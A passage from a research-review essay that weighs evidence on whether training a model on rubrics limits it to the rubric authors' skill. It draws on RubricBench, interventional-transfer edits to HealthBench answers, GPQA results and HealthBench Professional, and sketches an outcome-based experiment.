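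This is weak evidence that author skill doesn't matter, because the training method hides most of the difference between authors. It uses only the best and worst answers in each group, which are easy to tell apart. The small model and GPT-4o-mini agreed on the better answer in 85% of these pairs, although their rankings of all the answers correlated at only 0.34. Huang and colleagues expect a stronger rubric writer to help much more under GRPO, which learns from every answer in the group. Much of the rubrics' medical knowledge also came from the article, and the training set had only about 1,400 questions.

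RubricBench suggests a much larger role for the rubric's author. In its main experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked seven models to choose the better of two answers, using either a rubric the model had written or a human one. Human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 57.8% of the time with its own rubrics and 84.9% with human ones. Writing more rubrics or refining them repeatedly did not close the gap.

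One of their examples shows where the difference comes from. A user asks for Java code that converts every possible SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human rubric requires the answer to say that covering all cases is unrealistic. The model's rubric requires a particular software library and treats full coverage as achievable, so the honest answer fails. Overall, 13.7% of the model-written criteria were strict without being necessary, compared with 8.4% of the human ones. Better authors therefore seem to write fewer criteria that are merely conventional, which is why the graded-author design needs the cleaned arm.

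The gap measures judging, not training, and it comes from unusually hard pairs. Zhang and colleagues selected many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, all features that mislead models. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports cutting the gap from 24.1 points to 0.3 with the same judge, although human rubrics remained better on safety. If a better method can remove nearly all of the gap, most of it probably didn't come from knowledge that only the human authors had.

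In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) test whether satisfying one author's rubric also satisfies another's. GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 HealthBench prompts, then edited each answer as little as possible to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric. The researchers counted the physician criteria that the edited answers newly met and subtracted those that the edits had broken.

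Only the rubrics from Opus-5 produced a significant gain, of 11%. The effect was much larger when the researchers edited the answers to fail a model-written rubric. The answers then failed 55% to 70% of the physician criteria they had met before. When the researchers edited answers to meet one missing criterion at a time, 82% to 87% of the model-written criteria had no effect on any physician criterion. Physicians and models apparently agree on the basics but differ on what would improve an already good answer.

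This suggests that once a policy has mastered the basics, rubric training may mostly add what one rubric author cares about. But the extra criteria could be that author's conventions or real merits the physicians left out, and the experiment doesn't show which. Skalnes and colleagues didn't train a policy, and small edits may not resemble what training does. Their measure is also imperfect, because the physician rubrics scored physicians' answers above deliberately bad ones only about 60% of the time. Still, the edits take few resources and would make a good trial run before any of the four designs.

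### Partial evidence on passing the authors

GPQA has an answer key, so it is closer to an outside measure than another rubric is. Gunjal and colleagues report that training on science rubrics improved GPQA accuracy by up to 7% relative to training on a judge's direct ratings. If the model trained on direct ratings answered about 35% of the questions correctly, a 7% relative gain is about 2.5 percentage points, or five of the 198 questions in the version they used. They averaged ten runs, but all ten used the same questions, so averaging removes little of the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions.

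A gain on a multiple-choice test may also have little to do with knowledge. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on medical answers it had written itself, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 30.1% to 43.8%, probably because it got better at taking the test. Its GPQA score fell slightly, from 33.8% to 31.8%, so this result doesn't prove that the GPQA gain from rubric training had the same cause. But that gain can't show that a policy can surpass its rubric author, because o3-mini wrote the science rubrics and is far better at GPQA than the policy.

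The most informative experiment would start with a model that already outperforms its human rubric authors, train it on their rubrics, and test whether it still outperforms them. No published study appears to have done this.

Suitable models seem to exist. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of clinicians' real tasks, with rubrics that three or more physicians wrote and revised for each example. Physicians from the relevant specialties also answered every task, with unlimited time and web access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the physicians' answers scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and a version set up for clinical work scored 59.0.

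The physicians' own score shows that doctors can write criteria that other doctors' answers, and perhaps their own, often fail to meet, which leaves room for a policy to outscore doctors. But the benchmark tests finished models, so it doesn't show that rubric training produced their lead. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, although it chose examples that were difficult for its recent models, which should have made a lead harder to achieve. Rubric scores may also favor models simply because they write more thorough answers than busy doctors do.

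The outcome design could start from a model with such a lead. The same physicians would write the training rubrics, and accuracy would be measured against diagnoses confirmed later. If the model's rubric score rose while its diagnostic accuracy fell to the physicians' level or below, that would be direct evidence for the target reading. If it stayed more accurate than the physicians, their own level would not be a cap on that task.
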